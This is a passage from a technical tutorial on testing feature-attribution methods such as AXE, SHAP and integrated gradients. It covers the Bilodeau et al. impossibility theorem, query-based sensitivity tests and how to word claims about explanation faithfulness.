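AXE, too, can miss an error in an explanation, as the running rule shows. When S = 1, a correct explanation names A and the selector S. Suppose an explanation instead names A and the irrelevant feature N. Among instances with the same values of A and N, three quarters have the same output as the original. With enough neighbours, AXE therefore predicts the output correctly and gives the wrong explanation full marks.

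AXE also can't separate models that make identical predictions on the data, because it uses only the data, the predictions and the explanations. If N copies A, AXE gives "S and A" and "S and N" the same score for both networks, whichever feature each one uses. Rawal and colleagues claim only that AXE distinguishes models whose predictions differ, but users depend most on explanations when models make identical predictions. AXE is a useful measure of predictive value for models whose rule is unknown. It can't replace a known rule as a test of faithfulness, and the evidence for AXE came from models whose deciding feature the researchers knew.

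### An impossibility result

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods, the scores are not guaranteed to carry the information users want, which limits what passing a test means. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the output minus the average output for a baseline. A linear method, applied to a model that is a sum of single-feature functions, scores each feature from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

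A model with one feature shows the idea. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the instance x = 5, and compare three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 5 | Score for x | Effect of slightly raising x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 5 | 5 | Output rises |
| 1.5x up to x = 4, then 10 − x | 0 | 5 | 5 | Output falls |
| 1.25x up to x = 4, then 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | No change |

Completeness forces the score to be 5 in every row. An applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help gets the same explanation from a model where it helps, one where it hurts and one where it makes no difference.

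The theorem makes this general. Suppose a user wants to tell which of two possible behaviours the model has near an instance, using only the scores. For any decision procedure, let a be the guaranteed chance of being right when the model has the first behaviour, and b the guaranteed chance when it has the second. Then a + b ≤ 1. Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2, so the scores guarantee nothing better than a coin toss.

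The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around the instance, with some of the baseline outside the neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues say that discrete features with more than a few values would also work. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the instance and follow a simple bent line elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

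The running rule meets neither assumption. Each feature has only two possible values, and the tester knows the truth table, so only one model is possible. This is why a threshold of 0.2 could identify the pivotal features perfectly. The theorem implies that such success depends on limiting the possible models to a few simple ones, and a user with an unknown network has no such limit.

The guarantee is a worst case over all models in the class, so explanation methods might do better on real networks. For the simple family axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time at x = 1. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three image, and tested how well the methods predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output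 and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

The results show that a common use of SHAP scores is mistaken. They don't show that SHAP miscalculates, because its formula does not measure small changes around an instance. They also limit what a pass means, since exact agreement with Shapley values doesn't show that users can rely on the scores to answer questions about changes.

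For that kind of question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. They assume a limit L on how fast the output can change. To find out whether moving one feature by up to δ can change the output by ε, the user tries n random values in that range. The method never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect an effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features. This procedure is the continuous version of counting pivotal instances, and it needs no explanation method.

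### Wording the claims

A tester can avoid most overstatement by naming the method and its version, the reference, the models and the instances in the claim itself.

| Result | Claim it permits | Claim it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on a known rule, with a matched reference, a verified model and checked software | "M does not always find the features that fix a network's output" | "M is usually wrong on real models" |
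| Pass at every instance of one rule | "M matched the minimal sufficient sets at all 16 instances of this rule" | "M is faithful" |
| Pass on 20 rules drawn from a stated family | "M fails on fewer than 14% of such rules, with 95% confidence" | The same rate for trained networks |
| Low attribution to a planted cue in real data | "M gave only 69% of its attribution to a region the network had to use" | "The other 31% was wrong" |
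| Pass on a planted cue in the developer's own data | "M can find a cue of this kind and strength in this type of network" | "M found no cue, so the model uses none" |
| Discarded words ranked first | "M put a word the model did not need first in 4% of the reviews tested" | The same rate for all reviews |
| High AXE score | "The named features predict this model's output on these data" | "The model used these features" |

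Suppose a hospital's developers run SHAP on a scan classifier and see no attribution on the scanner's watermark. If SHAP found a planted watermark of similar size and faintness in an earlier test, they can report that SHAP would probably have shown a strong reliance on this one. If they skipped that test, or SHAP missed the planted watermark, they can conclude almost nothing from the missing attribution. In either case, they can measure the watermark's effect on the output directly by erasing it from a few hundred scans and running the classifier again.
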